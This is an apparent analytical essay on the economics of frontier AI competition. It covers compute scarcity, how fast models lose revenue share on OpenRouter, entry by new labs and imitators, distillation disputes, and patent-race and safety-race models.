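So far, one lab's growth has made more compute available. But factories and power stations take years to build, so supply is nearly fixed for a while. If one lab buys more chips during that time, other buyers get fewer, even if they have plenty of money.

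How much of an order adds to total supply depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to the price. For a small increase in demand, the standard economic result is

share of the order that is new supply = e_s / (e_s + e_d)

where e_s is the percentage by which suppliers raise output when the price goes up by 1%, and e_d is the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. Suppose a lab orders 100,000 extra chips. If e_s is 0.1 and e_d is 0.9, suppliers produce only 10,000 more chips, and other buyers give up 90,000. Some years later, with new factories open, e_s might have risen to 1.8. Suppliers would then produce about 67,000 more, and other buyers would give up 33,000. These values are illustrative, but they show why the same purchase can add little compute this year and much more by 2030.

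Rivals still end up with fewer chips in this example, even in the long run. They could end up with more if larger factories made each chip cheaper, if suppliers built more than the first lab ordered, or if the first lab didn't use everything it reserved. Something like the last case happened when SpaceX, which built data centres for its own AI lab, rented spare capacity to Anthropic. Parekh reports that under their May agreement Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month, and either side could cancel with 90 days' notice.

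Supply appears to have been tight in late 2026. Luo reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon all said demand for AI cloud services exceeded supply, and cites the investment firm Bernstein's view that the main bottleneck had moved from chips to data centres with electricity. Microsoft had the money to spend but cut its forecast for capital expenditure by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

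This scarcity also raised Anthropic's costs. In the third quarter the company spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). That spending, along with $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations, was the main reason an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. A lab that expects such prices to last has good reason to reserve capacity years ahead, which leaves less for labs that wait. OpenAI also raised its forecast for compute spending through 2030, from $665 billion to about $750 billion, according to Parekh. It may have been responding to Anthropic's contracts, but its own demand was also growing.

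Labs may compete for investors' money in the same way. OpenAI's record $120 billion funding round took months to close, and Primack argues that no single part of the financial system can now supply as much money as AI companies want. But a few days before Anthropic's share sale, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering. Investors often ask for more than they expect to get when a sale is popular, so true demand was probably lower. Even so, many still had money to invest in AI companies at that price.

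### How a bust would reverse the loop

The build-out increasingly depends on borrowed money. By Luo's incomplete count, Amazon, Google, Meta and the cloud company Oracle issued about $194 billion of bonds between the start of 2026 and 7 July, more than in all of 2025. Primack warns that a decline in AI use could undermine the entire American economy. Most Americans are exposed because their pensions and retirement plans hold shares in companies such as Meta and SpaceX.

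According to Luo, Elon Musk said bond investors were already becoming more reluctant to finance small AI cloud companies with no other source of revenue. He expected many of these companies to merge. Musk has an interest in the outcome because SpaceX, which he runs, also rents out compute.

A fall in sales would hurt a lab quickly because its income can fall faster than it can cut its costs. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic must pay for much of its compute whether or not it uses it. Tully examined contracts worth $630 billion and puts the non-cancellable share at 70%, or about $441 billion.

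The lab in the first example is worth $500 billion on sales of $20 billion. If its sales fell by a quarter, to $15 billion, and investors who had expected growth then valued it at only 10 times revenue, its value would fall by 70%, to $150 billion. Selling 5% of the company would then raise $7.5 billion instead of $25 billion. To raise the full $25 billion, the lab would have to sell a sixth of the company, and few people may want to buy. Lenders would also have less confidence in it.

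Its suppliers would be affected next. Nscale, one of the small cloud companies on Anthropic's list, has contracts worth about $103 billion, and Luo reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for 85% of them. If either stopped paying, Nscale might struggle to repay its lenders. Those lenders might then refuse to lend to other data centre companies, including some whose customers were still growing. Investors would also learn that AI sales can fall, and might value rival labs at lower multiples.

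Data centres already built would survive a bust. Their owners would probably rent out idle chips cheaply, and labs that still had cash could use them for research. New construction would fall much further than the amount of compute in use, so the loss of investment could take several years to slow the development of new models.

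## Why a better model from one lab forces the others to spend

When a lab releases a better model, some of its rivals' customers switch to it. The rivals' models still answer questions exactly as they did at release, because their parameters have not changed, but customers choose among the models on sale now. Economists call this kind of loss obsolescence. It puts pressure even on a lab whose view of AI's future has not changed, because a lab that stops improving its models can't keep its customers.

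### How fast a model loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured the loss with weekly records from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch models by changing one line of code. The study follows 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. A version is one set of trained parameters, so a model and its successor count separately. Each version's revenue share is the tokens it sold multiplied by its list price, divided by the marketplace's total paid revenue.

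They also needed a measure of capability that stayed comparable as the tests changed. They took benchmark scores from the testing organisation Artificial Analysis and applied a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates how hard each test is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results. Zero on the scale is the capability of OpenAI's GPT-4o of May 2024, and one unit is one standard deviation across the models on sale.

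A typical frontier model, meaning one in the top tenth for capability at release, lost half of its revenue share within twelve weeks and 96% within a year. Both periods start four weeks after launch, to give early customers time to adopt the model. GPT-4o reached 18% of paid revenue but had less than 1% a year after launch. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet held more than 80% in early 2025, then lost three quarters of that within four weeks when Anthropic released its successor and rivals released comparable models.

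A model version can lose share and still earn nearly as much if total revenue grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than at the start. But OpenRouter was growing much faster than the labs. If its revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, the same version would have earned 67–78% less than at the start.

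About four fifths of the lost share went to newer versions from rival developers. Price cuts on older models accounted for almost none of it, since developers seldom change a list price after launch. They compete by releasing models that offer more for the money, so the price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year.

The four-fifths figure depends on the assumption that customers like older models as much as ever. A leading model faces a comparable rival release more than once every two weeks, so there are hardly any weeks without one to use as a comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore tracked models that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices had not changed. They used the fall in those models' combined share to measure how much the alternatives had improved, then divided that improvement among the models that gained. If the old models were also getting slower or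 less reliable, this method would attribute too much of the loss to rivals. The rivals' part stays between 76% and 90% when the minimum age is anywhere from 12 to 45 weeks, but drops to 53% at 52 weeks. A lab's own newer models took between a tenth and a third of the loss, depending on how strongly customers prefer to stay with the same developer.

How quickly a frontier version loses share also varies by use. In programming, which makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, its share halves in nine weeks. In role-play this takes about seven months, and in translation the share did not decline.

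### What a lab loses by standing still

Zhang and colleagues derive a simple formula for a lab that stops improving while everyone else keeps up with the frontier:

rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ is the sensitivity of demand to capability, s is the lab's current market share, and g is the yearly growth of the best available capability. The researchers estimate θ at 2.74, which means that one extra unit of capability multiplies a model's share relative to any given alternative by e^2.74, or about 15. The formula includes 1 − s because a lab loses customers only to the alternatives, which hold that share of the market. The value of g was 1.03 units a year.

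Suppose three equally strong labs each have 27% of the market, and free, small or unidentified models have the other 19%. This is roughly how OpenRouter's market looked in spring 2026. If one of the labs stops releasing models, its rate of loss is 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.07 log points a year using unrounded inputs. A fall of x log points leaves e^(−x) of the original amount, so at a constant rate the lab would have about an eighth of its former share after a year, or 3.4% of the market. But the loss speeds up as the lab's share s shrinks, because 1 − s rises towards 1. Allowing for that, the lab ends the year with about 2.2%.

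The formula does well on average. Across twelve uses, from programming to trivia, the measured rate of loss was 0.96 times the predicted rate. For versions released after the period used to estimate θ, it was 1.03 times the predicted rate, though with a margin of error from 0.63 to 1.38. The formula clearly failed for translation, where it wrongly predicted a loss. When the researchers took every input from the earlier period, as a real forecast would require, the results were too noisy to be useful.

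The paper also found no relation between how capable a new rival model was and how much share an existing model lost over the next eight weeks. It attributes this to overlapping releases, since about three comparable models come out in each eight-week window. The data are therefore better evidence of steady pressure from the whole field than of the damage any one release does. If one lab had cancelled a launch, many of the customers it won might instead have moved to another lab's model a few weeks later.

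### Spending that replaces lost value

When assets lose value this quickly, most of the money spent on new ones only makes up for the loss. Net investment is the part left over, which adds to the total value of what a lab owns. If that value grows at a steady rate G and existing assets lose value at rate δ, then

net investment ÷ total investment = G / (G + δ)

Zhang and colleagues put δ for model versions at 3.2 log points a year and use 0.5 to 1.0 log points for G, or growth of 65% to 172% a year. The fraction G/(G + δ) is then 0.5/3.7 to 1.0/4.2, or 14% to 24%. So $7.6 billion to $8.6 billion of every $10 billion spent on new versions replaces value that competition has destroyed.

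The money a lab spends on replacing a model still pays for technical progress, because each new model is more capable than the one it replaces. The lab's customers benefit, but the lab's main gain is keeping sales it would otherwise have lost.

Research also produces data, methods and infrastructure that a lab can use in later models, and these last longer than a single version. When a release improved a developer's position relative to the five leading developers, the gain was 0.51 units of capability at first, 0.33 after six months and 0.20 after a year. Zhang and colleagues infer that this longer-lasting capability loses between 39% and 50% of its value a year. Anthropic's net investment in 2025 was 24% of the total if all its research compute went into versions, and 42% if half went into longer-lasting capability. For OpenAI, the figures are 19% and 36%. No developer discloses the split,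 so the range of 14–24% applies only to versions, not to a whole research budget or to data centres.

Models also go out of date quickly, which leaves labs little time to recover their costs. If a lab keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after paying to run the model, then by the researchers' estimates a version that cost $1 billion to develop must be earning $2.6–3.1 billion a year within about a month of launch to pay for itself. Few models could do that, but labs can carry on because they often make several versions from one pre-trained base and reuse what they learn. Still, a lab that releases a weak model may have to pay for the next one before it has recovered the cost of the last, which makes it more dependent on investors.

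### Jumping ahead, falling back or giving up

A lab that doesn't respond to a rival's release loses market share, but the release doesn't necessarily make improving its own model more profitable. If one of the three labs with 27% each improves its model by 0.3 units while the others stay put, its share rises to 46%, a gain of 19 percentage points. If a rival makes that improvement first, the lab's share drops to 20%, and matching the improvement raises it to 36%, a gain of only 16 points. In the demand model that Zhang and colleagues use, a rival's progress reduces the payoff from a small improvement for any lab with less than about 68% of the market.

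A large improvement can still be attractive. A lab level with its rivals has 27% of the market. It gains 19 points if it pulls 0.3 units ahead and loses 13 if it falls 0.3 units behind, which leaves it with 14%. If it spent half its time ahead and half behind, its share would average 30%, more than if it stayed level. The researchers conclude that a lab facing rivals who keep pace prefers either to jump ahead or to fall back and save money. In their calculations, a lab 0.3 units behind invests almost nothing, while one 0.3 units ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier.

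They then simulated a release race between two labs. Each month the research frontier moves forward, and each lab either pays a fixed cost to release a model at the frontier or keeps selling its old one. When a release costs 0.4–0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each lab releases four to six times a year, always one or two months after the other, and the lead changes eight to twelve times. When a release costs 4–6%, each lab releases only once or twice a year, and the lead changes two or three times. At costs of 1–3%, the simulation never settles into a stable pattern, because each lab's best plan keeps changing in response to the other's. On the real marketplace, the leading developer moved faster than the simulated labs. Its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's.

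In this simulation, the research frontier advances at the same speed whatever the labs do, so the simulation can explain why labs hurry to release finished work but not whether competition speeds up the research. The release cost includes evaluation and safety work, and lowering it leads to more frequent releases. A lab could therefore release sooner by testing less, although the simulation does not include that choice.

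Older research on competition helps explain why some firms fight back and others give up. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an industry with two firms. Suppose a technological leader earns $100 million a year, a trailing firm earns nothing, and two evenly matched firms earn $40 million each. A matched firm gains $60 million by taking the lead, and a trailing firm gains $40 million by drawing level. Now suppose fiercer price competition cuts the earnings of matched firms to $10 million each. Taking the lead is then worth $90 million, but drawing level is worth only $10 million. Matched firms have more reason to do research, to escape the competition, and trailing firms have less. Trailing firms might also hope to take the lead later, but in the full model this only partly offsets their weaker incentive to catch up.

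Aghion and colleagues tested the idea on 311 British companies between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited. Innovation rose with competition until profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales, and fell as competition increased further. Because innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, they also looked at changes in competition caused by privatisations, monopoly investigations and the European single market, and found the same pattern.

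A firm's response to a rival also depends on how far behind the firm is. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007) studied how existing firms responded when foreign firms set up new operations in Britain. Productivity growth and patenting rose among existing firms in industries close to the technological frontier, but not in industries further behind. This fits the idea that a firm has little reason to try if it is unlikely to beat a newcomer.

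Disk drives are a closer comparison with AI, because it is easier to see who is ahead. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that firms trailing the leader innovated more. One explanation is that a leader's new product mostly takes sales from its own older products, while a follower's takes customers from other firms. The pattern was weaker where many firms entered the market or where firms made drives for their own use. In both cases, a firm probably has less reason to watch a particular rival.

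The studies disagree about what a trailing firm does, and the size of the gap may explain much of this. A follower that can catch up with one good product has a lot to gain, while a firm several steps behind may need years of spending before it earns anything. The leading AI labs look more like firms within one product of each other, since they lose more than half of a new advantage within a year. But the leader in AI has kept releasing new models, even though Lerner's result might suggest it would slow down. Anthropic had the highest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, and it released eight of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in that time.

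Zhang and colleagues observed sales and releases, though, not budgets. None of these studies measured how much an AI lab raised its research spending because a rival had released a better model. Losing customers gives a lab a strong motive to spend more, particularly if it is near the front, but how much more it spends is still a guess.

### Whether the race has too little investment

Zhang and colleagues conclude that labs are not wasting money by taking customers from one another. When a lab improves its model, it takes some profit from rivals, which is no gain to society. It also gives customers benefits that they don't fully pay for, and the lab ignores these when it decides how much to spend. Labs invest too much if the profit taken from rivals is larger than the benefit customers don't pay for, and too little if it is smaller.

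The researchers assume that each lab sets the most profitable price given its rivals' prices. Then

profit taken from rivals ÷ unpaid benefit to customers = (1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s)

where s is the lab's share and s₀ is the share of the free, small and unidentified models. With s = 0.27 and s₀ = 0.19, the ratio is 0.54/0.73, or 0.74. It is below one because some of the lab's new customers come from models that earn no profit for any rival lab. A planner who counted labs' profits, customers' gains and the cost of compute would value a small improvement 17% more than the lab does.

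This version of the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Whenever s₀ is above zero, the formula gives a ratio below one, so no set of market shares could have shown that labs were investing too much. When the researchers dropped the pricing assumption and used various estimates of profit margins and of customers' sensitivity to price, the ratio ranged from 0.15 to 0.89. That is better evidence, but they had no price experiment to draw on. Their main estimate implies that a 1% price rise loses a typical model only about 0.7% of its customers, and a lab in that position could increase its profit by charging more. Most of their other estimates of price sensitivity are higher, and all of them still give a ratio below one.

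OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers who want to be able to switch. The data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts and people who use a lab's own chatbot. Their slower switching would not by itself change the ratio, because θ affects the profit taken from rivals and the benefit to customers equally. The ratio does depend on market shares. If three labs split 95% of the consumer chatbot market equally, the ratio there would be 0.93, and the case for more investment would nearly disappear.

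The comparison also assumes that rivals keep their plans fixed, though they would respond. In the two-lab release race, a planner would still want more releases than competition produces. For example, when a release costs 0.6% of annual revenue, each lab releases four times a year, while the planner would choose six or twelve, depending on the estimate of price sensitivity. Two labs that colluded to maximise their joint profit would choose three.

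A much larger omission is the risk of accidents. Suppose an improvement is worth $10 billion to a lab and, by the researchers' count, $11.7 billion to the planner. The lab then invests too little, but if the improvement also caused more than $1.7 billion in expected harm to everyone else, the lab would be investing too much. If a catastrophe would cost other people $100 trillion, the improvement would only have to raise its probability by about 1 in 60,000 to cause that much expected harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a danger of this kind, which all labs share but each takes only partly into account. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that two profit-seeking firms can race forever when the risk is low, even though a disaster would end the profits of both.

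The calculation includes what software developers gain from a better model, but not what their own users gain or what rival labs learn from the release. If those benefits are large, the improvement could be worth making at a higher risk than 1 in 60,000. A model that helped researchers prevent accidents would also reduce the harm weighed against these benefits.

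## How success brings in new competitors

Investors who become more confident in AI can give more money to existing labs or back new ones. Funding a new lab may matter more than giving the same money to an existing one, because a new lab sets its own release dates, may try ideas that the established labs rejected, and has to be included in any agreement to slow down. New labs also have less to lose. When Google held back its chatbot in 2022, it had a large search business and a reputation to protect, while OpenAI had much less of both.

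A new lab can also attract money that would not have gone to the old one. Microsoft reportedly wanted its deal with OpenAI to keep that lab away from Amazon and Google. Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic, and without it, they might not have backed any independent lab for several years.

### How many firms enter

Suppose a new kind of AI product will earn 100 in total if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Each firm that enters pays 6, and the entrants share the earnings equally. If p is the chance that the product works and n is the number of entrants, each firm expects to receive 100p/n. Firms keep entering as long as this is at least 6, so n is 100p/6 rounded down to a whole number.

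If firms think success is 10% likely, only one enters. It expects to receive 10, but with two firms each would expect only 5, less than the 6 it costs to enter. If a rival's launch raises the estimate to 50%, eight firms enter and each expects 6.25. A ninth would reduce that to 5.56, again less than the cost of entry. Total spending rises from 6 to 48, although no firm has increased its budget.

The count changes if the market doesn't divide equally:

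| | Success 10% likely | Success 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 firm spends 6 | 8 firms spend 48 |
| An incumbent keeps 60 of the 100 | Incumbent alone spends 6 | Incumbent and 3 entrants spend 24 |
| An incumbent keeps 90 of the 100 | Incumbent alone spends 6 | Incumbent alone spends 6 |
| One firm, chosen by luck, takes everything, and investors want an average of 9 back | 1 firm spends 6 | 5 firms spend 30 |
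| One firm takes everything, and a serious attempt costs 20 | No firm enters | 2 firms spend 40 |

A winner-take-all market does not by itself reduce the number of firms that enter. With eight equal entrants, a one-in-sixteen chance of winning 100 is worth the same on average as an equal share. Fewer firms enter if investors want compensation for the risk, or if a firm must match the biggest spender to have any chance. In the second case, only two firms enter, but together they spend almost as much as the eight did. Frontier AI looks more like this case than the equal split, so having few competitors doesn't imply low total spending.

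### Staff who leave to found rivals

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They did so before ChatGPT was released, so its success can't explain their decision, though it helps explain how much money Anthropic later raised. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute as OpenAI, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

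Later founders raised large sums much sooner. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab with other former OpenAI researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the industry, reports that the company raised $2 billion in its seed round in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. A seed round is normally a start-up's first and smallest round of funding.

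In 2026, several prominent founders came from Google. David Silver, who worked on game-playing systems at Google DeepMind, now leads Ineffable Intelligence. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind those systems and is valued at $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Former DeepMind researchers who had worked on Genie, a model that generates simulated worlds, founded Emulate, which was in talks to raise up to $700 million (Dina 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). In early December, Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which had hired 43 people, according to the news tracker AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

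Investors in a new AI company have no sales to examine, so they judge the founders mostly by their previous work. A lab's success therefore makes it easier for its staff to leave and raise money for their own companies. It may also make them rich enough to finance those companies themselves, as some Anthropic employees will be able to do now that its shares trade publicly.

When researchers leave to start a new lab, their old lab loses their work. OpenAI might have progressed faster if Anthropic's founders had stayed, so counting all of Anthropic's output as extra progress would overstate its effect on the field. A departure adds only any extra money the new lab attracts and whatever the founders can do there that their old employer would have prevented.

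The newest labs are still small. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the lab, which started in late 2025, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion in October 2026. Adding Discovery Loop's round and the most that Emulate was seeking brings the total to $2.9 billion, less than 5% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. These labs can't match the leaders' training runs, but they could still have a large effect by finding a method that the leaders copy. Flapping Airplanes, for example, is trying to train AI with less data and computing power.

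### Rich outsiders and conglomerates

Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI, started xAI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. xAI is now part of his company SpaceX. Meta had been building AI models for years, but in mid-2025 it reorganised the work as Meta Superintelligence Labs and hired researchers from its rivals. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund.

An owner with this much money doesn't have to persuade venture capitalists and may enter at odds that an ordinary investor would refuse. If Meta expects a rival's AI to draw people away from its apps, it can gain from having its own model even when the model loses money. In the entry example, a firm would pay the 6 to enter if that protected 20 of profit elsewhere, even if it expected to earn nothing from the product.

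Meta and SpaceX used their money to get close to the leading AI labs quickly. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Meta's lab had computing power equivalent to about 1.0 million Nvidia H100 chips, and SpaceX's had about 0.6 million. Its estimates for the other labs are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind and 1.2 million for Anthropic. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between its AI lab and its other businesses.

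But SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to both Google and Anthropic, so Musk's entry has added chips that two of his competitors use.

### Imitators

A newcomer can save money by learning from labs that have already done the expensive experiments. The oldest way to do this is to read their published research. OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, a design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper and that nearly all current language models use. Labs have since become more secretive. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable 2025 AI models in Epoch AI's database.

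Open-weight models help newcomers, who can continue training an existing model instead of starting from nothing. American companies responded to DeepSeek R1 partly by offering more open-weight models. Taboga lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as examples. Nvidia also published the training data and recipes for some of its models. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more organisations can use AI, whoever they are.

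Companies can also learn from a rival's outputs through distillation. A developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the good answers, and trains a weaker "student" model to produce similar ones. In a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, covers more than 300 Chinese documents, including one on this project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

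Distillation is legal, and labs routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but using it on a competitor's model without permission is disputed. On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If that is accurate, one lab's release can become another's training material by the next day.

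In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory that also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and claimed that it significantly shortened their development and cut their training costs. They also claimed that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

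The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the Global Times, a state newspaper.

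The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, competes with these labs and supports restrictions on selling chips to China. The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. The agencies list models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, so the agencies may mean the updates, but GPT-5 can't have helped train the original R1, which came out in January 2025 and alarmed Nvidia's shareholders.

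It is also unclear how much distillation helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Taboga notes that Moonshot's alleged queries to Claude were about coding, tool use and multi-step tasks, the areas where Moonshot later reported Kimi K3's strongest results. That fits the accusation, but every leading lab was working on those skills.

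Taboga gives a reason why copying should work less well for long tasks. The student learns from situations the teacher got into, so it may not know what to do after a mistake the teacher would never have made. If it departs from the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, its chance of departing at least once in T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If ε, the chance of a mistake at each step, is 1%, the chance of at least one mistake is about 5% in a five-step task and 63% in a hundred-step task. A distilled model also hasn't practised recovering from its own mistakes, as a model that learned by trial and error has. Labs can also hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. Distilled models may therefore do better on short tests than on long tasks.

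Imitation changes the number of competitors more than it changes their total spending. In the entry example with a 50% chance of success, if copying halves the cost of entry from 6 to 3, sixteen firms enter instead of eight, but they still spend 48 in total. Anyone who wanted all developers to agree on a pause would then have to persuade twice as many firms.

### How many developers there are

The number of AI companies receiving their first substantial investment has risen quickly. Investors newly funded 31 generative AI companies in 2019, 179 in 2023 and 214 in 2024 (Bett, 2025, *Number of newly funded AI companies in the world, 2013-2024*). Stanford HAI counts 311 in 2025. For AI companies of all kinds, the number rose from 2,049 in 2024 to 3,499 in 2025. Most of these companies probably build products on other firms' models, so the figures are weak evidence of how many frontier labs there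 are.

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic calculations. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* had identified over 30 such models from various developers. This count measures how many models passed a threshold first reached in 2023, and some of them were well behind the best models of 2025.

A few organisations still dominate the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. But about a fifth came from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, none of which existed before 2021. In October 2026, the best open-weight model in cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If a leading lab paused, a competitor would reach its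 present level fairly soon, at least in cyber capabilities.

### Whether more competitors slow progress

Some people argue that competition holds AI back because five labs each run similar experiments with only part of the talent and chips. Bell Labs, which belonged to the American telephone monopoly, invented the transistor with money that a company in a competitive market might not have had.

Imitators could also discourage expensive research. Suppose the first version of a product costs 30 to develop and has a 50% chance of earning 100. A firm that expects to keep all the earnings will try, because its expected earnings are 50, more than the cost. If it thinks an imitator will take half, its expected earnings fall to 25, less than the cost, so it doesn't try and the imitator has nothing to copy.

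Splitting compute among labs probably slows progress less than it seems to. The five labs in Epoch AI's estimates together had 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Mertens and colleagues' estimates of the link between compute and test scores imply that a model scoring 50% would reach 56–61% with 3.5 times the training compute. That is a real gain, but putting all the compute in one lab would mean losing four independent attempts to find better methods. The calculation leaves out the compute a single lab would save by not repeating experiments. That benefit could be larger, because labs use most of their research compute for experiments, though a monopolist might not use the saved compute for research at all.

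Investment data provide little evidence that newcomers reduce the leaders' funding. Private investment in generative AI more than tripled in 2025, to $170.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI, while the number of newly funded companies rose by 45%. Across all private AI investment, the average deal grew by 46%, and the number of deals above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28. OpenAI's $40 billion round and Anthropic's $13 billion round together equaled nearly a third of the generative AI total. But the same optimism may have increased funding for both leaders and newcomers, and the leaders might have raised even more without competitors.

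Imitators don't seem to have destroyed the prize either. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. Imitators may have forced prices down, but the market has grown fast enough for the leaders to keep investing. If growth slowed, the argument that imitation reduces investment would become much stronger. In the entry example with a 50% chance of success, cutting the prize from 100 to 50 reduces the number of entrants from eight to four and total spending from 48 to 24.

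The objection could draw support from the number of notable models, which fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, even as more companies entered. But Epoch AI chooses these models by hand and keeps adding older ones, so the counts for recent years may be too low. The count would also fall if a lab released one excellent model instead of three mediocre ones, even though that lab had not slowed down.

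Mergers and failures have reunited some of the divided talent. Inflection, founded in 2022, trained one of the first models at GPT-4's scale, but in March 2024 Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff. In July 2025, Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a company that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology. The value of mergers and acquisitions among AI companies rose by 133% in 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

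These deals also encourage people to start companies, because founders know that a larger firm may buy them out if they can't win. If an entrant in the example expects to recover 2 of the 6 it spends, its effective cost is 4, and twelve firms enter instead of eight when the chance of success is 50%. Google or Microsoft will later absorb some of these firms, but by then the firms will have hired researchers and bought chips.

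## Why labs competing for one prize go faster than they would together

More competitors can also make each firm work faster. Economists have studied this since the 1970s with models of patent races, in which several firms work on the same invention and only the first to finish gets the patent. A firm that spends more has a better chance of winning, but this lowers its rivals' chances.

Suppose two firms want a patent worth $100 million. Each can work at a normal pace for $10 million or at a fast pace for $30 million. Firms working at the same pace each win half the time, and a fast firm beats a normal one 80% of the time. The firm's average profit is then:

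| | Rival works at normal pace | Rival works fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm works at normal pace | $40 million | $10 million |
| Firm works fast | $50 million | $20 million |

Working fast earns a firm $10 million more whatever its rival does, so both firms work fast and each makes $20 million instead of $40 million. Both would gain by agreeing to keep to the normal pace, but each could then gain by breaking the agreement.

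*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) studied how the number of firms affects the speed of research when each firm chooses only once how much to invest. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. They also found that firms may work too fast while taking too little risk that their projects will fail.

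In later models, such as the one Christopher Harris and John Vickers published in 1987, firms can watch each other's progress and respond. According to Fudenberg and Koh, this work covers firms that move early to shut out a rival, firms that leapfrog the leader, and firms that fall behind and get discouraged. The research itself doesn't cause a disaster in any of these models.

### Cutting safety to finish first

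*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is small, even a weak team can overtake the best one by giving up a little safety.

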